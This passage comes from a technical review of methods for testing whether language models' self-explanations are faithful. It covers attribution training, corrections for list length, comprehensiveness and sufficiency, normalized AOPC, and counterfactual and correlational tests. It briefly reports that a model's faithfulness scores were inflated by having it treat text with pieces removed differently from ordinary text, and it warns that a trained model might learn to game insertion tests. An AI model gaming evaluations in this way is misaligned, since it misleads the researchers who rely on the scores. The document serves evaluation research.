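Training also changed how the models answer. After attribution training, accuracy on tweets rose from 0.737 to 0.804 for the 7B model and from 0.712 to 0.788 for the 13B model. Perhaps the models came to rely more on a few emotional words, or to react more strongly to [REDACTED]. Either change would help almost any list pass.

Blanking out random words would test whether the gain comes from better explanations. If random blanks flip the trained model's answers more often than the untrained model's, part of the gain comes from something else. Another test would be to run the check on the trained model with the untrained model's explanations, which are lists of words. If those lists pass almost as often as the trained model's own, training has mainly changed the answers.

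Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran controls of this kind on a related task in *Introspective Coupling*. Like Li and colleagues, they trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a cue such as a hint. They took the correct predictions from the model as it was before training. To keep its behaviour stable, they penalised the model for departing from its original answers. Its behaviour still changed somewhat, so they could score every explanation against both the original model's behaviour and the trained model's own.

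The trained model's explanations matched its own behaviour better than they matched the original model's, although its training data described the original model. On the hint task, when the two behaviours called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour 79% of the time. When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty, the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better.

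They then checked whether the new behaviour had simply become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained model, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The trained model had explained the original with the same accuracy. The new behaviour was therefore no easier to learn, yet the trained model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time.

The Tulu-2 models' explanations may not reflect changes in the models in the same way. Doi and colleagues did not penalise changed answers, and their low-rank correction had an inner dimension of only 64. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, models trained with a dimension of 80 or less explained themselves no better than they explained the original model, and the advantage appeared only at 96. The tasks and models differ, so the threshold may be different for tweets.

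If the Tulu-2 models' lists do describe how the models behaved before training, the scores could understate what the models learned. Running the check on the untrained model with the trained model's lists would settle this without any new training.

### Fixed habits about words

The models may also have picked up a habit that happens to pass the check, such as always naming an emotional word. To test this, Doi and colleagues look at which words appear most often in passing explanations from the 13B model with attribution training on tweets.

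| Test | Most frequent words |
|---|---|
| Attribution, tweets | not, no, good, don't, miss, hate, sad, can't, love, bad |
| Attribution, headlines | Iraq, Afghan, Arafat, Iran, Oracle, Putin, Google, Baghdad, Microsoft, Stocks |
| Counterfactual, tweets | (a deleted word), happy, hate, good, bad, love, terrible, worse, great |

The model names countries, politicians and companies when it explains headlines, which it never did in training. In counterfactuals it adds or substitutes emotional words but not negations, although negations are common in its attributions. Doi and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that the model may have learned to explain more generally.

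The lists rule out a model that names emotional words whatever the task, since such a model would not answer "Oracle". But the model could still be naming the word most typical of the label. "Iraq" is typical of world news and "Google" of technology, and one can know that without knowing anything about this particular model. The contrast with counterfactuals is also weaker than it looks, because deleting a word is the first item on the list of counterfactuals, and the deleted word may often be "not".

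The lists also cover only explanations that passed the check, which itself filters out words that don't affect the answer. Doi and colleagues give no such list for the untrained model, which might well favour the same words.

The control could be a simple program that counts which words go with which label across the training tweets, then names the word in each new tweet that is most typical of the model's answer. If its choices passed as often as the trained model's, the training would have taught the model little beyond common associations between words and labels. An easier version would swap the explanations between the two Tulu-2 models. If the 7B model's lists work as well on the 13B model's answers as the 13B model's own lists, there is no sign that either model has learned anything specific to itself.

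### A direct test of multi-word knowledge

Each of these controls would rule out a rival explanation. One could also test the hoped-for explanation directly, using tweets like the soup review, where no single word changes the answer but some pair of words does.

Finding pairs of words that flip the answer when blanked out would take a manageable amount of compute. A tweet of 13 words contains 78 pairs, and about two thirds of the 5,000 test tweets have no single word that flips the answer. Blanking out every pair in those tweets would take perhaps 300,000 runs, less than half the number used to build the training explanations for tweets. One could then ask the trained and untrained models for exactly two words each and count how often they name a pair that flips the answer.

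The result would also need to be compared with a baseline, the pair of words that have the most influence separately. In the soup review that pair is "disgusting" and "awful", so a model that had only learned to rank single words could still find it. Ranking single words is more likely to fail where words work in combination. If the trained model beat this baseline, it would have learned something about how words act together that its one-word training did not cover.

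## Comparing lists and edits of different lengths

A longer list is more likely to include a word that matters, even if the model picks its words at random, so pass rates for lists need correction for length.

### How much length alone can do

Take an invented 12-word sentence in which blanking out any one of three words flips the model's answer. A random list of words passes the self-consistency check if it includes at least one of the three. A random two-word list misses all three with probability 9/12 × 8/11, or about 55%, so it passes 45% of the time. In general, a random list of k words passes with probability

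$$P(k) = 1 - \binom{9}{k} \Big/ \binom{12}{k}$$

where the fraction is the share of all k-word lists that contain none of the three.

| Words in the random list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lists that pass | 25% | 45% | 62% | 84% |

A model with no idea what drove its answer could thus more than triple its score by listing five words instead of one.

How much a longer list raises the chance of passing depends on how the words combine. If the answer flips only when all three words are removed, as in a review that makes the same complaint three times, random three-word lists pass less than 1% of the time and random five-word lists about 5%. A fixed deduction per word therefore can't be fair to both sentences.

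Blanking out the whole text doesn't guarantee a pass either. In a sentiment task with two labels, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that doing so flipped the label only half the time. Gemma-2B, one of the models tested, labeled every blanked-out text negative, so the label could never flip for a text it had already called negative.

Half of the test tweets that Doi and colleagues used are positive. If the Tulu-2 models give every fully blanked tweet the same label, then blanking out every word would pass on roughly half the tweets. The trained models' multi-word attribution scores are no higher than that. The scores by word count suggest that very long lists don't fully explain this result, but testing the models on fully blanked tweets would show how high a score padding the lists could produce. This would take very little compute, because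 all fully blanked tweets of the same length look alike.

### Fixing the number of words

The simplest remedy is to ask every model for the same number of words, but no single number suits every text. One word is too few for tweets whose classification can't be flipped by blanking out a single word, while asking for three makes the model pad its list on tweets where one is enough.

If a model ranks its words, the researcher doesn't need a fixed limit and can blank them out in order until the answer flips. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) includes this among its measures of faithfulness and reports the smallest fraction of the text that must be removed. For the soup review, with the ranking "disgusting", "awful", "soup", the answer would flip after two words were removed, so the padding at the end would make no difference. But Doi and colleagues' models don't rank their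 words, and a text gets no score if its answer never flips.

### Grouping by the number of words used

Doi and colleagues grouped lists by length, but this is only a partial control because each model determines which tweets get short lists. A change in which tweets get them can by itself raise the score in every group.

Suppose a third of the tweets are easy, a third medium and a third hard, and that a list passes 80% of the time on easy tweets, 50% on medium ones and 20% on hard ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that these rates don't depend on which model wrote the list or how long it is. Before training, the model lists one word for easy and medium tweets and two for hard ones. After training, it lists two words for the medium tweets as well.

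| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One-word lists | 65% (easy and medium) | 80% (easy only) |
| Two-word lists | 20% (hard only) | 35% (medium and hard) |
| All lists | 50% | 50% |

Both groups' averages rise by 15 points, although results don't improve on any individual tweet. Moving the medium tweets raised both averages because they were the worst in the one-word group and became the best in the two-word group. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

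Training can change explanation lengths unevenly. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reinforcement learning made prose explanations shorter, especially those that did not mention the word or phrase the researchers had inserted. Explanations also stayed longer when the insertion was a user's opinion than when it was a random word. After this training, a group of short explanations contains a different mix of cases than before. Nobody has checked whether one-word training has a similar effect on the Tulu-2 models' lists.

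One could compare the models only on tweets for which both listed the same number of words. Both would then be tested on the same texts, but the result would apply only to those tweets.

Dividing by all tweets works better, because moving tweets between groups cannot raise the score. The score for each limit k is the number of tweets for which the model gave a passing list of at most k words, divided by the total number of tweets. In the example, the score at a limit of two words is 50% both before and after training. At a limit of one word, it falls from 43% to 27%, because the model now uses two words where it used to pass with one.

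### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A pass-or-fail check ignores how far the model's answer moved. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting parts of each text, proposed two scores that use the probability of the answer instead. Let R be the list of words, x the full text and ŷ the model's answer:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-R})$$

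$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the listed words are removed, so higher is better. It is the same as the influence formula that Doi and colleagues used to build their training data, except that it removes a whole list. Sufficiency is the drop when only the listed words remain, so lower is better.

With more invented probabilities for "The soup was awful, truly disgusting", the two scores look like this:

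| List | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| disgusting | 0.97 − 0.91 = 0.06 | 0.97 − 0.93 = 0.04 |
| awful, disgusting | 0.97 − 0.40 = 0.57 | 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01 |
| all six words | 0.97 − 0.40 = 0.57 | 0.97 − 0.97 = 0.00 |

"Disgusting" has low comprehensiveness but good sufficiency, since the word supports the answer on its own. Together, these scores describe a redundant text better than a failed self-consistency check does.

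Neither score penalises padding, as the last row shows. A longer list removes more from one version of the text and leaves more in the other, so both scores tend to improve with length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had to fix the length too. For methods that give every word a score, they kept as many of the highest-scoring words as people had marked on average in that dataset. They also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. Those percentages suit long documents, but in a 13-word tweet, 5% is less than one word and 50% is six or seven.

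A model may also be less sure of its answers after training, which limits how far they can fall. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each score with the "null difference", the change in the model's output between the full text and an empty one. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) writes out the resulting formula for sufficiency, turned around so that higher is better:

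$$S(R) = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid R)\big), \qquad NS(R) = \frac{S(R) - S(0)}{1 - S(0)}$$

S(0) is the value for an empty text. If the model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.40 for an empty soup review, S(0) is 0.43, and "disgusting" alone gets a corrected score of (0.96 − 0.43) / 0.57, or 0.93 out of 1. The correction takes only one extra model run per text, but it does not adjust for length.

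*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* also tracked both scores over the course of a model's training, using passages that people had marked as evidence. The scores sometimes kept fluctuating considerably after the model's accuracy had settled. The passages stayed the same, so these changes came entirely from the model, which is a reason for caution when comparing a model's scores before and after training.

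Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs. Their method works because text with pieces missing looks unlike ordinary text, so a model can treat it differently. The self-consistency check also feeds the model texts with pieces missing, so the same method could probably inflate its scores too.

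### Random lists and best lists of the same length

One can measure what a list achieves beyond its length by blanking out the same number of random words in the same text and subtracting their pass rate from the list's. DeYoung and colleagues report random scores for comparison, averaged over ten runs. On film reviews, LIME, which estimates each word's importance by varying the input, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random words. On a task of checking claims against source texts, the model's attention weights scored 0.037 against 0.034, so by this measure they were barely better explanations than random words.

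Each model needs its own random lists, so that the subtraction also removes much of any gain that comes from answers flipping more easily.

It also helps to include a list of zero words, which means running the unchanged text again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs, so some answers may flip with nothing blanked out. Doi and colleagues avoided most of this variation by always taking the model's most likely output, but in chat assistants the output is usually picked at random from the likely ones.

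Subtracting a random list's pass rate penalizes long lists, even when every word in them matters. In the 12-word sentence, a list containing only important words always passes. Its pass rate is 75 percentage points higher than a random list's when both have one word, but only 38 points higher when both have three. A model that correctly names all three important words therefore gets about half the credit of a model that correctly names one.

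Dividing by the largest lead possible at that length corrects this:

$$\text{adjusted score}(k) = \frac{P_{\text{model}}(k) - P_{\text{random}}(k)}{P_{\text{best}}(k) - P_{\text{random}}(k)}$$

P_best is the pass rate of the best possible k-word lists. A score of 0 means the model's lists do no better than chance, and 1 means they do as well as the best possible lists of that length. For the 12-word sentence, a model whose lists pass 90% of the time scores 0.87 with one word and 0.74 with three. One should average the pass rates over all texts before dividing, because the formula divides zero by zero on a text that no list can flip.

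*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows why the best possible score matters, using two simple programs that each add up the weights of four words. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first program, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the words one by one in order of importance lowers the first program's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in total, an average of 0.75. The average is 0.90 for the second program. Both orderings are perfect explanations, but the second scores higher because its program relies mostly on one word.

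To fix this, they find the best and worst orderings for each model and text, then place the explanation on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Both perfect explanations then score 1. The limits differ just as much in real models. On one set of short Yelp reviews, the best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second.

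Scaling often changed which models looked most faithful, but it rarely changed the order of explanation methods within one model. On news texts, the rank correlation between the scaled and unscaled comprehensiveness scores was 0.90 for the methods but only 0.25 for the models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Edin and colleagues say that scores need scaling even when comparing copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point, so the same surely applies to a model before and after training on 50,000 explanations. Edin and colleagues also suspect that counting how many words it takes to flip an answer has the same flaw, because a model that relies on fewer words flips sooner.

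The drawback is that trying every ordering quickly becomes impossible as texts get longer. Edin and colleagues therefore used beam search, which builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but the news texts required keeping 1,000. They think this may be because some words have an effect only when removed together, which a narrow search easily misses.

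Tweets are short enough that such shortcuts aren't needed. A 13-word tweet has only 377 lists of up to three words. Trying all of them on a sample of 500 tweets would take under 200,000 runs per model, less than a third of what Doi and colleagues needed to build their training data for tweets. The same runs would also give the exact random pass rate, which is the average over all lists of a given length. Five-word lists would take more runs, since a 13-word tweet has 1,287 of them.

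An adjusted score still doesn't show whether the model chose the right length. A five-word list in which four words are padding can get full marks when compared only with other five-word lists, so the score has to appear next to the lengths.

### Explanations left out of the score

Doi and colleagues leave out answers that break the format or the word limit because the prompts stated these requirements explicitly. Breaking them therefore shows a failure to follow instructions and is not evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Leaving out answers with too many words also prevents a model from passing by blanking out most of the text.

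This is reasonable, but it greatly affects some of the comparisons. The table shows the 13B model's results on tweets in the one-word setting. The last column counts every excluded answer as a failure and divides by all 5,000 tweets.

| Style | Answers scored, before → after training | Pass rate among scored answers | Pass rate over all 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 4,618 → 4,964 | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.13 → 0.25 |
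| Redaction | 1,291 → 4,719 | 0.110 → 0.204 | 0.03 → 0.19 |
| Counterfactual | 1,072 → 4,516 | 0.303 → 0.595 | 0.06 → 0.54 |

Attribution looks much the same whether the count covers only scored answers or all tweets. Among scored answers, the redaction score slightly less than doubles and the counterfactual score doubles. Over all tweets, the redaction score rises almost sevenfold and the counterfactual score rises eightfold.

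The pass rate over all tweets measures how often a request for an explanation produces one that is both usable and faithful. By that standard, training greatly improved redaction and counterfactuals, mostly by teaching the model to follow instructions. The pass rate among scored answers comes closer to showing whether the model can identify what drove its answer, which is what Doi and colleagues want to know. But it compares the untrained model on about 1,300 redacted tweets with the trained model on more than 4,700.

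The excluded tweets are probably not a random sample. A model that can detect when one word is not enough may break the limit on the tweets where a single word would have failed. Excluding those tweets would make the untrained model look better than it is. Other habits could make it look worse.

The exclusions cannot account for the gain in attribution. Even if all 382 attributions excluded before training would have passed in the correct format, the untrained model would score 0.21. The trained model scores 0.25 with all of its own exclusions counted as failures.

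This isn't certain for the other two styles. With 3,928 counterfactuals missing, the untrained model's score could be between 0.06 and 0.85, while the trained model's is between 0.54 and 0.63. For redaction, the untrained score could be between 0.03 and the one-word ceiling of about 0.30, compared with 0.19 to 0.25 after training. The high values are unlikely, but readers can't rule them out from the published counts. Scoring both models only on tweets where both gave a usable answer would narrow the range. Doi and colleagues publish no counts for the multi-word test, which is the most important result, so readers can't calculate the same ranges for it.

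Madsen and colleagues exclude more, discarding both refusals and every text that the model misclassified. They ask the model to edit each text to have the opposite of its correct sentiment. If the model has wrongly called a positive review negative, they are asking it to make the review negative, and it can pass without changing a word. Doi and colleagues avoid this by asking for an edit that changes the model's current answer. Madsen and colleagues' rule would also be a problem in a before-and-after comparison, because training that changes accuracy also changes which texts count.

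### The size of an edit

A counterfactual edit can be larger than necessary, just as a list can be padded. One can reward smaller edits, but a small edit may not change the model's output.

Kalyvas and colleagues compared their prompts in 20 settings, one for each pair of model and task. Their "rationale-guided" prompt has the model list words before editing them. They also used a plain request for a minimal edit and a request made in the same conversation as the original answer. They measured how close an edit stayed to the original by dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1.

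The rationale-guided prompt produced the closest edits in 15 of the 20 settings. In 15 settings, its edits also overlapped most with what people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues still conclude that these edits were less faithful and may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision.

Their figures support this only in part. The rationale-guided prompt flipped the answer less often than the same-conversation prompt in 13 settings, but more often than the plain prompt in 11. The trade-off is clearest in the three largest Qwen models, for which the rationale-guided prompt produced the smallest edits and the lowest success rate of the three prompts on both tasks. On film reviews, the largest of these models succeeded less often than with the plain prompt, but closeness rose from 0.78 to 0.89. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama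 model's edits to film reviews became smaller while its success rate rose.

Closeness is also misleading when it includes failed edits, because an edit that barely changes the text scores as very close to the original even if it leaves the model's answer the same and so explains nothing. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model almost never changed its answer with either prompt, yet closeness rose from 0.50 with the plain prompt to 0.83 with the rationale-guided one.

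*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* measures size only for edits that changed the model's answer. Its inputs are small tables, such as a person's age and education, so it could run the model on every possible input and find the smallest change that flips each answer. An edit's excess distance is how much further it goes than that smallest change, on a scale where 1 is the full width of the dataset. When OpenAI's o3 could edit freely, every edit flipped its answer, but the average excess distances were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 on the three datasets. When it was asked for the smallest edit that would flip its answer, the excess fell to 0.02 or less, but only about 40% of the edits worked.

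Even these tiny excess distances make the model look better than it is. A very cautious edit succeeds only when the input was already close to flipping, so the successful edits come mainly from the easiest cases. The success rate and the size of successful edits should therefore be considered together.

Nobody can try every possible edit of a tweet, but the limit used for lists also works for edits. This means measuring the share of all tweets that the model flips by changing at most one word, at most two, and so on. An edit that changes more words than necessary counts only at the larger limits, and one that changes too few to flip the tweet never counts.

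### A protocol for reporting by length

A before-and-after comparison of lists or edits could report the following:

1. Ask both models for exactly one, two, three and five words on the same texts, and separately let them choose the number. Publish the exact prompts.
2. For each length and model, give the number of texts, the number of usable answers, and the pass rate over each of those totals.
3. Run each model on the unchanged texts, on fully blanked texts, and on texts with the same number of random words blanked out.
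4. On a sample, try every list of up to three words to find the best possible pass rate, and give the adjusted score next to the raw one.
5. Where the models choose the length, show how many words they used before and after training, and the share of all texts with a passing list of at most k words.
6. For edits, give the share of all texts flipped within each limit, and the average size of the successful edits.

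## Scoring free-text explanations of different lengths

The self-consistency check can't score prose, because a sentence such as "The writer is complaining about having to get up early" doesn't identify which words to blank out or edit. Researchers instead make a controlled change to the input, called an intervention, see whether it changes the model's answer, and then check whether the explanation mentions the intervention.

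### The Counterfactual Test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Counterfactual Test, which inserts a word or short phrase into the model's input. If the model's answer changes, the insertion influenced it, so the explanation of the new answer should mention the insertion.

In one example, a model was given a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument and had to decide whether it implied "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither proves nor rules out the second. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction". The model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person, when the expected reason was that the suit is black. The explanation failed because it didn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

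Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on small models trained to imitate human-written explanations. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the texts, as well as words proposed by a second model trained to find insertions that change the answer. Of the texts where some insertion changed the answer, 41% to 88% had at least one such insertion that the explanation didn't mention, depending on the model, the task and the source of the insertions.

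Trying more insertions per text uncovers more failures in the same model, so failure rates from two studies are comparable only if both searched for insertions in the same way. Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation can mention the inserted word and be wrong about everything else. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not a complete measure of faithfulness.

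The choice of denominator also matters. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that answer questions about pictures, using software to remove one object from each picture. The main version of its score is one minus the fraction of all examples in which the answer changed and the explanation didn't mention the object. In a check on 500 pictures, removing the object changed one model's answer only 9.4% of the time, so explanations that never mentioned the object would have scored about 0.91. Across eight models, the average scores were between 0.90 and 0.95, which left little room to tell good explanations from bad ones.

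Dividing by the influential interventions alone avoids this problem, and the rest of this section uses that version.

The insertion itself also may not have caused the change. Atanasova and colleagues note that an insertion might shift a model's focus to another part of the text, but they expect this to be rare. In the picture study, the same software redrew the 500 pictures without removing anything, and the model's answer still changed 3.6% of the time. So more than a third of the changes attributed to a missing object might have come from the redrawing. Inserting an odd adverb could have a similar effect, in which case an explanation that leaves the adverb out isn't clearly wrong.

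### Repeating the whole input

A model can get a perfect score on the Counterfactual Test by repeating the entire input as its explanation, because the explanation then always includes the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and argued that a useful explanation must also leave out what didn't matter.

Their results contain a milder version of the same problem. They gave Llama 2 models 20 worked examples with human-written explanations to imitate, and inserted words into texts from three tasks:

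- e-SNLI uses the sentence pairs of SNLI, with explanations added.
- ECQA consists of common-sense questions with five possible answers.
- ComVE consists of pairs of sentences, and the model says which one violates common sense.

The table shows results for the largest model when it answered before explaining. The last column is the correlational score described below, where 0 means that mentions carry no information about influence.

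| Task | Influential insertions left out of the explanation | Correlational score |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The human explanations for ECQA justify the right option and refute the wrong ones, and models that imitate them repeat much of the question. The models' explanations therefore mention most insertions, whether influential or not, so a reader learns almost nothing from a mention about whether the insertion was influential. The ECQA explanations still score as the most faithful of the three datasets on the Counterfactual Test.

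*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still compares explanation methods using the plain Counterfactual Test, with 20 insertions per text, so a method could score best simply by producing longer explanations.

### Correlating mentions with influence

Siegel and colleagues replaced the Counterfactual Test with a correlation that measures whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than other insertions.

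They measured influence by how far the insertion moved the probabilities of all the labels. If x is the original text, x′ the text with the inserted word, and c runs over the labels, the total variation distance is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \big|\,p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x')\,\big|$$

D ranges from 0, when the inserted word doesn't change the model's probabilities, to 1. In an example from Siegel and colleagues (2025), a text describes a teacher warning her class in a museum, and the model judges whether she is trying to have the class enjoy a field trip. It gives "neutral" a probability of almost 1. When "exultantly" is inserted before "enjoy", "neutral" falls to 0.028 and "contradiction" rises from 0 to 0.972, so D is 0.97. The model's explanation mentions "exultantly". In another example, the model judges whether an old man is outdoors, and the inserted word is "greyish", describing a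 building. The answer changes from "neutral" to "entailment", with a D of 0.94, but the explanation says only that the man is sweeping the ground. A faithful explanation would have mentioned "greyish", even though it sounds like a poor reason for the answer.

Let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between M and D over the dataset. The simpler phi-CCT, from the 2025 study, replaces D with I, which is 1 if the model's answer changed and 0 if it stayed the same:

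$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(M, D)}{\sigma_M\,\sigma_D} \qquad\qquad \text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(M, I)}{\sigma_M\,\sigma_I}$$

Here cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. Both scores run from −1 to 1. Phi-CCT needs only the model's written answers, which helps because companies don't always release label probabilities. But it misses some large shifts in probability. An insertion that raises a label from 1% to 49% counts as having no influence, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% may count as influential.

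Neither score can be raised by mentioning things indiscriminately. The proof is short. The covariance in phi-CCT is

$$\mathrm{cov}(M, I) = P(M{=}1, I{=}1) - P(M{=}1)\,P(I{=}1)$$

and if mentions are statistically independent of influence, the first term equals the product of the other two. For instance, if 10% of insertions are influential and the explanations mention 60% of insertions regardless, then 6% of insertions are both influential and mentioned. The covariance is 0.06 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0. The same argument works for CCT. In a finite sample the score will differ slightly from zero by chance, but it approaches zero as the sample grows. (Explanations that always repeat the whole input make σ_M zero as well, so the correlation is strictly undefined, but researchers treat it as zero.)

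In 2025 Siegel and colleagues turned this into a general criterion for measures of faithfulness by asking how high a model can score when what its explanations mention is independent of what influences its answers. They proved that such a model can score a perfect 1 on the Counterfactual Test, using the example of a model that guesses its answers at random and repeats the input as its explanation. On CCT and phi-CCT, such a model can score no higher than 0.

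The guarantee excludes only explanations that contain no information about influence. As with one-word attributions, that information needn't be specific to the model. For example, anyone can guess that "blue" matters when the other sentence mentions a black suit. Siegel and colleagues also warn that a model trained on these scores might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs in its explanations, since those are the kinds of word the test inserts.

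### Two kinds of error

A mention can be treated as a prediction that the insertion was influential. One can then count how often the prediction is right, as with a medical test:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-influential insertions that they mention.

The Counterfactual Test measures only the true positive rate. An explanation that repeats the whole input has a true positive rate of 1, but its false positive rate is also 1, while an empty explanation has 0 for both. Longer explanations generally raise both rates.

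Some false positives penalize an explanation for citing a valid reason. Suppose a model confidently classifies "The soup was awful" as negative, and someone inserts an adjective to make "The disgusting soup was awful". The answer stays the same, so the insertion counts as non-influential. An explanation that cites both "disgusting" and "awful" then gets a false positive, though either word would justify the answer. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that inserting one word at a time cannot reveal redundant reasons like this. This affects long explanations more than short ones, because a long explanation has room for both reasons.

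Phi-CCT depends on the two rates and on how common influential insertions are. Suppose there are P influential insertions and N non-influential ones. Then the explanations mention TPR × P of the first kind and FPR × N of the second, and the remaining insertions go unmentioned. Putting these four counts into the formula for the correlation of two yes/no variables, and writing k for the ratio P/N, gives

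$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k\,\text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,\big(k\,(1-\text{TPR}) + (1-\text{FPR})\big)}}$$

The score is zero when the two rates are equal, as the proof requires. But the score for a given pair of rates changes with k, which depends mostly on which words the researcher inserted.

### When few insertions matter

A hypothetical model's concise explanations mention 40% of influential insertions and 5% of the others. Its comprehensive explanations mention 80% and 30%, respectively. The table shows the model's phi-CCT on a dataset where 1.4% of insertions change the answer and on another where 50% do.

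| | Concise | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| phi-CCT when 1.4% of insertions matter | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| phi-CCT when half of insertions matter | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Concise explanations look more faithful on the first dataset and less faithful on the second, although the model mentions influential and non-influential words at the same rates on both. The ranking reverses when about 26% of the insertions are influential.

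Counting the mentions shows why. Of the 10,000 insertions in the first dataset, 140 are influential. The concise explanations mention 56 of those and 493 of the others, so about 10% of the words they mention mattered. The comprehensive explanations mention twice as many influential words, 112, but also 2,958 that had no influence, so fewer than 4% of the words they mention mattered. The second dataset has far fewer irrelevant words to mention by mistake, and the shares are 89% for the concise explanations and 73% for the comprehensive ones.

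Phi-CCT combines both ways of looking at the explanations. Its square is the product of two differences:

$$\text{phi-CCT}^2 = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \big(P(I{=}1 \mid M{=}1) - P(I{=}1 \mid M{=}0)\big)$$

The first difference is how much more often the explanations mention a word if it mattered than if it didn't. The second is how much more likely a word is to have mattered if the explanations mention it than if they don't. Only the second changes with the makeup of the dataset. In the first dataset, the second difference is 0.093 for the concise explanations and 0.032 for the comprehensive ones. This outweighs the comprehensive explanations' lead of 0.50 to 0.35 on the first difference.

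Phi-CCT uses the phi coefficient, a standard measure whose behaviour statisticians know well. Machine-learning researchers call it the Matthews correlation coefficient. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) shows that the pairs of rates with equal coefficients form ellipses, whose shape depends on how common the positive cases are.

Siegel and colleagues found the hypothetical pattern in a real model, the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters. Both CCT and phi-CCT were higher when they asked the model for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. The effect was strongest on ComVE, where only 1.4% of insertions changed the model's answer.

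Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. If a reader wants to know which details of an ordinary text mattered, and most of them didn't, a long explanation full of irrelevant details is less helpful. But the 1.4% comes from inserting random adjectives and adverbs, and nobody reads explanations to learn about those. A score for comparing models shouldn't depend on that figure.

One remedy is to choose the insertions so that half are influential, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* does before using agreement between mention and influence as a training reward. Another is to publish both rates, which lets readers use the formula to calculate phi-CCT for any k they consider realistic and makes studies with different insertions easier to compare.

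### F-AUROC

Balancing the insertions doesn't settle which explanation length to score. F-AUROC, which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids choosing one. They ask the same model for explanations of several lengths and measure how good the explanations are across the whole range.

Each length gives a point on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Two more points come free, because any model could say nothing (0, 0) or repeat the whole input (1, 1). F-AUROC is the area under the outermost line that joins these points. The name combines faithfulness with AUROC, the usual abbreviation for the area under such a curve. For the invented model, the area has three parts:

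| Part of the line | Width | Average height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence to concise | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Concise to comprehensive | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Comprehensive to repeating everything | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Total | | | 0.79 |

If mentions were independent of influence, every point would lie on the diagonal and the area would be 0.5. That is the lowest possible score, and 1 is the highest.

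The straight lines between points are justified because a model can reach any point on them by mixing explanations of different lengths. If it gave concise explanations half the time and comprehensive ones the other half, it would mention 60% of influential insertions and 17.5% of the others, which is halfway between the points for those two lengths.

If the comprehensive explanations mention everything the concise ones do, the area is also the probability that a randomly chosen influential insertion first appears at a shorter length than a randomly chosen non-influential one, with ties counted as half. For the invented model, this probability is 79%.

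F-AUROC is 0.79 on both invented datasets because neither rate depends on how many insertions matter. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found the same for classifiers in general. As positive cases became rarer, the Matthews coefficient changed but the area stayed mostly flat, fluctuating a little when positive cases were extremely rare.

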